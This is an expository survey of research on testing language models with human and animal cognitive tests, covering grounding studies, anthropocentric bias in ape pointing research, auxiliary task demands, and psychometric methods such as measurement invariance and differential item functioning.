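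Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, found that the delay can last into adulthood. They studied deaf people in Nicaragua, where children at newly opened schools began to create a sign language in the late 1970s. The first of these children learned an early form of the language with few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking. As adults, they did poorly on a false-belief task that required little language, and worse than younger signers who had learned a later, richer form of the language. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

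These adults had decades of social life behind them, so contact with other people evidently isn't enough. The study was small, and it can't fully separate the effect of learning the signs from the effect of having more conversations about what people think. Either way, people usually acquire this capacity through conversation, and going without that conversation caused a real deficit. The low scores shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact of tests designed for hearing people.

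Language models lack bodies, but their training text is full of people discussing what others know, want and wrongly believe. The Nicaraguan adults had bodies, feelings and company, but few words for mental states. Their difficulties therefore give no reason to expect a model to fail false-belief tasks because it lacks a body. The adults' difficulties also don't show that reading conversations can replace taking part in them.

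### What language models recover from text

Testing a model trained only on text can show how much information about the senses is available in language. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people in two earlier projects. Seven of the 18 rating scales measured properties not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

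The researchers tested four models that were available in 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. When first asked the sensory and motor questions, the models replied that they had no body and so couldn't experience anything. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. This turned a self-report item into a question about people, which a model can answer correctly without having any sensations.

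For each scale, they tested whether a model's ratings agreed less with an individual person's ratings than two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
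| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

This standard is fairly easy to meet, because one person's ratings are noisy and two people often disagree. The correlations with people's average ratings show a similar decline. GPT-4's ratings correlated 0.93 with the human average for how good or bad a word's meaning is, but only 0.66 for the hand and arm. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. They suggest this is because people describe movements less often than sights or sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

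Images seemed to help. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a correlation on the visual scale of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The 2025 paper tested whether the models with images had improved most on scales closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's over PaLM.

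However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways besides images, and it also improved where images should have helped little. People's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision (a correlation of 0.01). On taste, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of the agreement between two people, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short. GPT-4 also roughly matched the agreement between two people on sensations inside the body. The title's claim that models don't recover sensorimotor features therefore fits the three weaker models better than GPT-4.

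In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already encodes. If it encodes a lot, a model trained only on text isn't cut off from the senses in the way the comparison assumes. They propose testing models trained on other kinds of sensory data, such as sound, to see what each adds.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, further on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words instead of giving it more senses. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar. On a separate set of words, the match rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, so the model hadn't just memorised ratings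 of particular English words. Before the extra training, its visual ratings had correlated −0.08 with people's even though GPT-4o-mini accepts images, so learning from images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like ratings.

The extra training improved the model's ratings without giving it new senses, so its poor ratings beforehand don't show that it needed a body to do better. But the training did supply reports from people with bodies, much as sighted friends can teach a blind person about colour. It may also have taught the model how people use the rating scale. Training on similar information presented as questions and answers barely improved the ratings, which suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to the rating task.

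A model may also know about an experience but seldom bring it up. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory or motor content, feelings and other inner states, social content, and word associations, then checked whether the models used each category for the same nouns as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The leading models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

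When the researchers instead asked models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, colour, touch and other dimensions, the best model's correlation with people rose to 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models did better at rating but not at listing. A model can therefore have much of the relevant knowledge and still leave out feelings when nobody asks about them. Lacking a body is at most part of the explanation, because models trained only to predict text also lack one, yet they matched people's lists moderately better than models further trained to be assistants.

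## Anthropocentric bias in tests of animals and of AI

Psychologists who compare animals with people often give another species a task that suits human children and then have to explain why the animals fail. They risk anthropocentric bias, which is judging other minds by human standards without a good reason. The better-known opposite, anthropomorphic bias, is seeing human qualities in something without enough evidence. Researchers who test language models can make either mistake, but psychologists have argued about both for longer, particularly over whether apes understand pointing.

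### Apes and pointing

In the object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of two opaque containers, then points or looks at the right one. The subject picks a container, and guessing is right half the time. Infants succeed at about 14 months, but great apes have often done no better than chance. *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* (Kirchhofer et al., 2012) notes that chimpanzees readily follow a person's gaze to food they can see. When the food is hidden, the subject must also work out why someone is pointing at a dull container. Many researchers concluded that chimpanzees don't understand that the person is trying to help.

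In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) examined nine studies that compared apes directly with children and credited the children with a better understanding of other minds. Most of the apes had grown up in institutions, where people seldom pointed things out to them, whereas the children had grown up with adults who did so every day. Experimenters also tested the apes through cage bars or mesh and the children without a barrier. They recruited most of the children through advertisements but took whichever captive apes were available. In eight of the nine studies the ages of the two groups didn't overlap, and one compared 12-month-old infants with apes averaging 19 years old. Any of these differences could have produced the gap between apes and children, so the studies can't show that the gap is due to evolution.

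Leavens and colleagues compare this reasoning with early intelligence testing in the US Army. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher, presumably because they knew more English and more about American customs. The psychologist Carl Brigham instead argued that recent arrivals came from less intelligent European populations, a conclusion he later withdrew.

One of the nine studies tested whether subjects would gesture towards something out of reach without first moving closer. The infants were less than 2 metres from a toy, and about half pointed from where they were. The apes started 6 metres from some food, and all went up to it before gesturing. When Leavens and other colleagues presented food to 166 chimpanzees at distances like those used for the infants, about half also signalled from a distance.

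Upbringing also seems to matter. In another of the nine studies, eight apes did worse on average than children aged two and a half to three at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Two of them, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, had grown up among people and did about as well as the children. Two animals are too few to prove much, but their success doesn't show in the group average. Hopkins and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, add that Kanzi, a bonobo, understood spoken requests such as "Put the telephone on the TV". It would be odd if apes could learn to follow spoken requests but not pointing.

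Dogs usually do well on the object-choice task, which some researchers attribute to thousands of years of domestication. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, pooled 71 studies of 2,534 dogs and non-human primates. They classed 91% of the dogs but only 6% of the primates as having close daily contact with people. A barrier separated the experimenter from 99% of the primates but fewer than 1% of the dogs. In one study, putting a fence between dogs and the experimenter cut their success by 31%. Animals with more human contact did better when the pointing was brief or far from the container, but not when the experimenter held a finger close to it.

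Individuals usually learn what pointing means by growing up among people who point. An ape that missed this experience may really be unable to follow a pointing finger, even though comparing it with humans is unfair, but its failure doesn't show that its species can't learn. Leavens and colleagues note that children need about nine months to follow pointing to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow it to something behind them. They would consider a species incapable only if its members still failed after very extensive training. By that standard, they accept that apes can't learn to talk, because apes raised in human homes hear speech for years without acquiring even a modest spoken vocabulary.

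They also argue, more radically, that because nobody can observe a mental state directly, explaining behaviour by hidden beliefs or intentions is like explaining it by demonic possession. They acknowledge that this argument would also rule out crediting children with an understanding of other minds. It seems too strong, because researchers can test a claim about a hidden cause if it predicts success in new situations where a simpler explanation predicts failure.

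### Changing the procedure

Many small changes to the object-choice task raise apes' scores, and *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes several. Apes do better when the containers are further apart and when the experimenter makes eye contact while giving the cue. Chimpanzees do better when the experimenter is already looking at the right container when the chimpanzees enter the room, and when the experimenter reaches for the container as if to take the food. This last result might mean that chimpanzees understand rivals better than helpers. But in that version they also had to open a panel before choosing, which may have made them choose more carefully.

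Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, tested whether chimpanzees fail to follow pointing because they aren't paying attention. Nine chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary each had a key that could open only one of two boxes, and one box held the tools they needed to get grapes. Each animal had 12 trials in each of three conditions.

| What the experimenter did | Average success |
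|---|---|
| Pointed and looked at the box, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
| Pointed and looked at the box silently | 53% |
| Looked at the box and made food grunts, without pointing | 46% |

Only the first result was reliably better than chance. It falls between the scores of children aged 14 months (64%) and 18 months (77%) in similar tasks. Four of the nine chimpanzees had also taken part in the study by Kirchhofer and colleagues. Three of those four now chose correctly at least nine times out of 12 when the experimenter used every cue.

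Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees understand helpful pointing once they attend to it. The experiment shows that chimpanzees can use the gesture, but they might do so without understanding the person's intention, for instance by treating an outstretched arm as a sign of food. The sample is also small, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the grunts.

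These chimpanzees had only occasional contact with people, so a human upbringing doesn't seem to be necessary. *Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees*, a 2022 study of 138 chimpanzees, found no effect of rearing, according to Melis and colleagues. But the experimenters in that study put a finger right next to the container, which may have drawn the animals to it, and most of the animals had taken part in earlier cognitive studies. Melis and colleagues suggest that apes raised by people do better mainly because they pay more attention to people. If so, much of the apparent effect of missing human experience was due to inattention, which an experimenter can fix by calling the animal's name.

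### Exaggerating what people can do

Even with a fair procedure, researchers have to decide what counts as having the capacity. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of defining a vague term, such as "theory of mind", by human-level ability while also exaggerating what humans typically do. Animals then have to meet a standard that humans often miss.

Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* takes most of its examples from the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic about theory of mind in animals. Chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what a competitor can see, but have largely failed in cooperative situations. Povinelli and his colleagues don't count this as theory of mind, because they reserve the term for reasoning about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on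 this ability in most everyday dealings with each other. Sceptics about animals' memory for past events likewise require a conscious replay of the event. Human memory often reconstructs events instead, and people can feel sure they remember things that never happened.

Buckner objects to treating exceptional human abilities, without argument, as the only genuine form of a capacity, but not to studying them. He would judge a definition by how many cases it covers and how much it explains about them. A definition that leaves out most of ordinary human social life covers very few cases.

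Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that when a hypothesis explains a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Buckner reads this as a rule for choosing criteria that researchers can apply fairly to both groups. They should avoid verbal tests unless verbal skill is part of the capacity and, as far as possible, give animals learning histories like those of the people they are compared with. They should also treat people's reports of their own thinking as behaviour that may mislead. The rule still allows a criterion that people usually meet and animals don't.

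The same rule makes sense for language models. Someone who denies that a model has cognitive empathy because it misreads one story in five should find out how often people misread the same stories. This requires testing people, because how empathetic they think they are barely predicts how well they do on empathy tasks.

### How a competent model can fail

In a 2026 paper in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in research on language models. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model that fails a task always lacks the competence the task is meant to measure. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model that succeeds by a method people don't use isn't really competent.

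Millière and Rathkopf list three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail. The most familiar is auxiliary task demands. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was the better English sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity to grammar than the answers did. A model can apparently follow a grammatical rule without being able to answer a question about it, much as a child can.

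Unequal conditions can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the guard who the visitors like carries are rusty", in which "are" has to agree with the distant word "keys". People did better than the models, but Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

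A third case is still in dispute. Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Models matched or beat the average person on a range of such tasks. Lewis and Mitchell then asked the same kind of question using a scrambled alphabet. The models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces a model to count letter positions, which models of the time did unreliably without a tool, such as one for running code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

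Millière and Rathkopf think counting could explain the drop. They call a demand auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal success at the task. This makes their explanation testable, because a model that can reason by analogy should recover once it has a reliable way to count. Lewis and Mitchell's method is still useful for testing an unfamiliar mind, because a model can't solve the scrambled version by recalling familiar letter sequences. The drop in scores shows that something in the scrambled version is hard for the model, but it takes further experiments to find out what.

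A second kind of auxiliary factor is a limit on computation. A model often does better if it can write out intermediate steps than if it has to answer immediately. In one example, someone putting glow sticks into jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to say what is too big. An experimental model that could repeat its internal processing favoured "jars" at first and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more repetitions.

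The third kind is interference inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It developed a general method that worked for new sums, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until further training removed them.

To illustrate mechanistic chauvinism, Millière and Rathkopf also use addition. A model that looks up memorised sums isn't competent, because it can't handle new ones, but a model with a general method is competent even if no person adds that way. They warn against building the physical make-up of a brain into the definition of a capacity, since a computer would then fail whatever the evidence. This is a good reply to the claim that a model can't work out that Rosa is grieving unless it does so as people do. It isn't a good reply to the claim that affective empathy requires feeling something,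 because that definition leaves open what the system is made of.

### Is a missing experience an auxiliary factor?

A model's failure on a test sometimes comes from an auxiliary demand. In the story about soup on Anna's numb chin, for example, a researcher could add a sentence explaining that Anna can't feel her chin. If the model then answers correctly, an auxiliary demand caused the original failure.

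But Millière and Rathkopf's examples all concern a competence that the animal or model already has. The model that needed more processing could already solve the puzzle about the jars, and an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may recognise itself but not care about the mark. When people usually acquire a capacity through a particular experience, a respondent that hasn't had the experience may never have acquired the capacity. Better test conditions won't help in that case, though teaching might.

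Millière and Rathkopf define competence in terms of ideal conditions, and these can't include a different past. Almost any baby would speak Finnish if it grew up in Finland, but a baby in Peru doesn't have a hidden competence in Finnish. An ape that has never seen anyone point is in a similar position to the baby in Peru, whereas a chimpanzee that follows pointing as soon as someone calls its name already had the competence.

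It can be hard to tell a missing capacity from a missing experience, because a helpful hint may also give away the answer. Telling a model that people's throats often tighten when they hold back tears would supply information it might lack because it has no throat, but it would also more or less reveal that Rosa is grieving. A fairer test would explain the sensation in general terms and then use several stories in which a tight throat has different causes, such as fear, an allergy and grief.

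### Should researchers stop giving human tests to AI?

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) go further than asking for fairer conditions. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the same human trait before checking that the test measures that trait in models. Until the test is validated in this way, a low score doesn't show that a model lacks the trait.

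Psychologists choose and score a test's items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and models don't belong to it. The trait a test measures also may not carry over to models. Psychologists developed ideas such as personality by observing people with bodies and social lives, and other traits might better describe how models differ from each other.

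Similar scores don't prove that a trait is shared, either. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every statement in a personality questionnaire. Half the statements are reverse-scored, so those answers count as 2, and the average is 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66. The model therefore scores like an ordinary person even though it gave the same answer to every statement.

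Sühr and colleagues don't offer a finished test, but they want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, starting from how models actually differ from one another. Anxiety might turn out to be meaningless for models, and some useful traits might have no human equivalent. Researchers would first have to answer some basic questions that the paper raises. One is whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population, since it can play many characters. Another is what a representative sample of models would be when many of the thousands available derive from a few originals. But AI researchers can do things that psychologists can't, such as asking the same model the same question again with the answers in a different order, or training several models on the same material before a test.

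*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly warns about tests from animal research. Some experiments on whether chicks understand that hidden objects still exist rely on the chicks' instinct to attach themselves to a particular object, which AI systems lack. The paper also points out that AI systems have done well on IQ tests for decades, though most experts didn't consider them as intelligent as people.

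The heart-monitor comparison seems apt for statements about feelings, but less so for performance items. A clinical thermometer can correctly measure the temperature of bath water, although a reading of 39 degrees doesn't mean the bath has a fever. Similarly, a false-belief task might show whether a model can keep track of who knows what, even if the model's score doesn't mean everything a child's would. This is compatible with Sühr and colleagues' argument, since they accept that comparisons with people can be informative and that a human test could be valid for models if researchers checked it. They also say that anyone who claims to measure a trait with a human name has to show that what they measure relates to other things as the human trait does.

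One reply to Millière and Rathkopf is that models learn from human writing, so human cognition is the natural standard. They agree that researchers have to start with human cognition, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, which researchers can revise as they learn how models work, rather than as a list of requirements. Training on human text makes a model more likely to pick up human distinctions, such as the one between grief and irritation, but it doesn't show that the model's test score reflects the same process as a person's.

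Another reply is that people who use AI need results that matter to people. A widow who confides in a chatbot needs it to recognise grief, even if the test it failed was unfair to systems without bodies. This is a good reason to keep testing abilities that matter to people, but the tests don't have to be ones written for human respondents. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose having people and AI solve tasks together, which lets researchers measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. A trial of conversations with bereaved people would be more informative for the widow than a model's answers to an empathy questionnaire.

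Researchers can reject human tests and still learn from the people who design them. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2025) mainly recommends methods. Testers would estimate how informative each question is and choose questions to suit each model. Although the paper's title sounds like a direct rebuttal of Sühr and colleagues, they also want to borrow methods from psychology, including its professional standards for developing tests.

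Another objection is that sympathy for models can itself become a bias. Millière and Rathkopf grant that seeing human abilities where there are none may be the more irresponsible mistake. Sühr and colleagues worry mostly about that mistake, fearing that a high score on the bar exam encourages lawyers to trust a model that invents court cases, and that companies may describe their chatbots in human terms to avoid liability for harm the chatbots do. But their argument also applies to low scores. Someone who dismisses a model's success on an empathy test because the test was made for people can't cite its failure on the same test as proof that it has no empathy.

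## Measurement invariance between people and models

Before psychologists compare the average questionnaire scores of two groups, such as people who answered in Lithuanian and people who answered in English, they check whether the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. Researchers can run the same check on people and language models. It starts from an equation that relates each answer to the construct the questionnaire is meant to measure.

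### The factor model

The standard equation, called the factor model, is:

response = intercept + loading × construct + error

An invented test of cognitive empathy has six short stories. Respondents write what the main character feels and why, and graders give each answer 0 to 10 points. Researchers set the scale of the construct, cognitive empathy, so that the average person is at 0. The intercept is the average number of points that respondents at 0 get on a story, say 6. The loading is the number of points each extra unit of empathy adds. With a loading of 1, respondents one unit above the average person get 7 points on average. The error is everything else that affects the answer to that one story, such as a misread word.

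Nobody can observe the construct, so researchers infer the loadings from how the answers vary together. If respondents who do well on one story tend to do well on the other five, a single construct may explain the pattern. The stories whose scores correlate most strongly with the others get the highest loadings.

A test is measurement-invariant if the equation is the same in both groups. *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance* (Meredith, 1993) gives a more general definition, in which respondents at the same level of the construct have the same probability of giving any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each holding one more part of the equation equal across groups.

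| Level | What is equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other measures |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the amount of error | Also the spread and correlations of raw scores |

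Claiming that models have less empathy than people requires scalar invariance, because without it a lower average score could come from different item intercepts. Strict invariance is hard to achieve with language models, since settings such as temperature change how much their answers vary at random.

Some comparisons fail at the first or second step. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, and compared the results with the answers of 263 employees. On a scale of work engagement, 10 of the 37 models produced loadings no more similar to the employees' than if the items had been shuffled. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, likewise found that three models' answers to personality questionnaires didn't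 have the structure found in people's answers. In such cases, the models may have no stable structure or just a different one. The failure is also easy to miss because, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a model's answers can have an acceptable Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how closely a test's items agree, and still not fit the human structure.

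A factor found in models' answers may reflect only response bias, the tendency to choose one end of a scale regardless of the item's content. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with people on 29 psychological instruments and found that response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' responses and 9–16% in people's.

### Comparing one level with the next

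To test for scalar invariance, researchers fit the equation twice, first letting the intercepts differ between the groups and then holding them equal. Statisticians call the two versions nested because the second adds restrictions to the first. These restrictions can't improve the fit, so researchers check whether they worsen it by more than chance would.

The chi-square statistic is a common measure of misfit. For the six stories, holding the intercepts equal removes six free quantities and adds one, the difference between the groups' averages on the construct. If the intercepts are equal, chi-square rises by about 5 on average, and by more than 11.07 only one time in 20. A rise above 11.07 counts as evidence against scalar invariance.

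In a very large sample, even trivial differences pass that threshold. Many researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use Cheung and Rensvold's rule, under which a drop of more than 0.01 counts against the more restricted version.

Samples of language models tend to have the opposite problem. Suppose 20 models take the test, and the error on each story has a standard deviation of 2 points. The average error across the 20 models then has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a story that is half a point too hard for models would be hard to detect. Finding no violation in such a small sample is weak evidence of invariance.

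### Two items that look like a deficit

Suppose people and language models have the same average empathy, 0, and every story has a loading of 1. In two of the six stories, the decisive clue is a bodily sensation, like Rosa's tight throat, and the intercepts of these stories are 1.5 points lower for models.

| | Each of the four other stories | Each of the two bodily stories | Average of all six |
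|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Language models | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The models' average is 0.5 points lower than people's (2 × 1.5 / 6), although their empathy is the same. If a researcher holds all six intercepts equal, the analysis places the models about 0.5 units below people in empathy. But the equal-intercept model fits the data badly, because a real difference of 0.5 would lower the marks on every story by half a point, whereas four stories show no gap and two show a gap of 1.5.

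The researcher can then let the two intercepts differ between the groups and hold the other four equal, which is called partial invariance. The estimated difference in empathy falls to zero, and the two intercepts account for the missing points instead. The four stories with equal intercepts serve as anchor items, which put people and models on the same scale.

A researcher can't tell from the data alone which items should be the anchors. If the researcher anchors the scale on the two bodily stories, the models come out 1.5 units below people in empathy, and the other four stories come out 1.5 points too easy for them. This version predicts the same marks, 7.5 − 1.5 = 6 on the four stories and 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 on the two. Choosing the larger group as anchors doesn't solve the problem, because in a test with four bodily stories and two others, the anchors would be the bodily ones. It is better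 to choose anchors before seeing any scores, by arguing that each item requires the capacity but not the experience.

Freeing the two intercepts is also a decision to treat the bodily sensation as incidental to the construct. If the sensation is part of the construct, or the usual way to learn what the stories require, the researcher has removed evidence of a real deficit. The models then equal people only in the kind of empathy that the four anchors measure.

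### When every item needs the experience

Now suppose that all six stories require an experience that models lack, and that each intercept is 0.5 points lower for models. People average 6 on every story and models average 5.5. One explanation is that models have the same empathy as people but lower intercepts, which gives 5.5 + 1 × 0 = 5.5. Another is that the intercepts are equal and models have less empathy, which gives 6 + 1 × (−0.5) = 5.5.

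The factor model makes identical predictions in both cases, including for how the marks on different stories correlate, so testing more respondents wouldn't help. A researcher who follows the usual steps holds the intercepts equal and lets the averages on the construct differ. The model then fits perfectly, and the researcher reports scalar invariance and a deficit in empathy that may not exist.

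Adding any amount *c* to a group's average on the construct and subtracting loading × *c* from each of its intercepts leaves every prediction unchanged. Only intercept shifts proportional to the loadings are completely hidden. If the loadings ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, a drop of half a point on every story would be detectable, because a real difference in empathy would affect some stories three times as much as others. But a missing experience may well lower scores most on the stories that depend most on empathy, and then its effect would be hard to distinguish from a real difference in empathy.

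Invariance testing can reveal an experience that only some items require, but it misses one that every item requires. For example, every item in a questionnaire of "I feel" statements requires having feelings. The testing can also miss an unfair advantage that applies equally to every item. If models had read all six stories and the marking guide during training and gained half a point on each story, the gain would look like greater empathy.

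### Differential item functioning

For items that are simply right or wrong, researchers usually use item response theory, which predicts the probability of a correct answer. In a common version, this probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the respondent's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. When discrimination is high, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains, a small change in ability can make a big difference to the result. Some versions add a floor for guessing, such as 25% for a question with four options.

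An item shows differential item functioning if its difficulty or discrimination differs between groups. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5 for both groups, but a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for language models. At an ability of 0, a person has a 50% chance of getting it right and a model has an 18% chance. One group is at a disadvantage at every level of ability when only the difficulty differs, but the gap changes with ability and can reverse when the discrimination differs. Making every item harder for a group by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the group's ability, so the identification problem is the same as before.

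Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied the idea to a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken and to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 20 times each and pooled the 120 answer sheets. For each question, they used logistic regression to predict whether a respondent would answer correctly, based on how many of the other questions that respondent got right. They then added whether the respondent was a student or a chatbot, and flagged the question if that improved the prediction enough.

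The regression flagged 10 questions on each test. Four of the chemistry questions and six of the exam questions favoured chatbots over students with the same overall score, and the rest favoured students. Zeinfeld and colleagues also tried the Mantel–Haenszel method, which sorts respondents into bands of similar ability and compares the odds of a correct answer within each band. Their table of Mantel–Haenszel results lists all 20 of these questions as favouring the opposite group. The raw chemistry scores are consistent with the regression.

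As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people 50 times, so that any flagged question was a false alarm. The regression produced no false alarms on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, three questions had false alarm rates above 10%, including one of the ten that the regression had flagged for chatbots. Scores on these three questions were barely related to scores on the rest of the test, so they recommend leaving such questions out. The check doesn't cover respondents as alike as 20 runs of one chatbot, because each replacement group consisted of different people.

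A flag doesn't explain why a question works differently. Two chemistry experts who tried to explain the flagged questions thought that chatbots avoided some common student misconceptions but had trouble with subtle wording, calculations with many steps, and diagrams that leave out some of the particles. On one diagram question, 92% of students answered correctly, but only 48% of the chatbots' answers were right. However, the experts knew in advance which group each question favoured, and they didn't examine the unflagged questions for comparison. One of the questions that favoured chatbots also involved several stages, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The cause of a difference could be just as hard to identify in an empathy test if the bodily stories happened to be longer than the others or used rarer words.

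Matching can also mislead, since the matching score may include unfair items. Suppose a language model and a person have the same total on the six stories, but the model scored lower than the person on the two bodily ones. It must have scored higher on the other four, which then look too easy for models. Researchers try to correct this through purification, which means removing the flagged items, matching respondents on the rest and testing again. This works well only if most of the original items are fair.

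### A multi-group analysis of MMLU

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

They mainly compare two groups of questions rather than two groups of respondents, so they call their method an "item-side analogue" of invariance testing. They used the benchmark's own classification to separate 3,153 questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from 10,889 others. They measured nine features of each question's wording, such as how long a chain of reasoning it seemed to need and how many of its words were names. They then compared a statistical model in which these features affected difficulty in the same way in both groups with one in which the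 effects could differ.

Treating every question as independent gave a test statistic of 138, where anything above 17 would have been significant. But questions on the same subject often share sources and authors, and allowing for this reduced the statistic to 28. A stricter check, suited to a small number of subjects, gave a p-value of 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Of the nine features, only the share of names clearly differed in its effect between the two groups. Names made STEM questions harder but had almost no effect on the others. Together, the nine features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty.

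Paquin and Jain also compared groups of respondents, but used families of language models instead of groups of people. They used the Mantel–Haenszel method to compare each family with Llama models of similar ability, and found moderate or large differences on 43% of the questions for Mixtral models, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. The method flagged a larger share of the STEM questions than of the others, both at first and in a second pass that matched models only on questions without such differences.

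These figures are a problem for any comparison between people and language models as a single group. An item may be fair to one family and unfair to another, and pooling the families would hide this. But many models in a family derive from the same original model, so some of the flags may only reflect what happened to be in that model's training data. Paquin and Jain treat this analysis as supplementary.

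### Few test-takers and many items

Psychologists developed the standard item response theory software for human exams, in which many people answer relatively few questions. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities may cluster.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods used in recent benchmark studies. They simulated models' answers under 18,000 conditions, using realistic item characteristics and abilities drawn from six benchmarks. Classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle large benchmarks but sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed.

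Jiang and colleagues didn't compare models with people, but their results matter for such comparisons. Differential item functioning is a difference between two groups' item estimates, so an estimation error in the smaller group can look like a difference between people and models.

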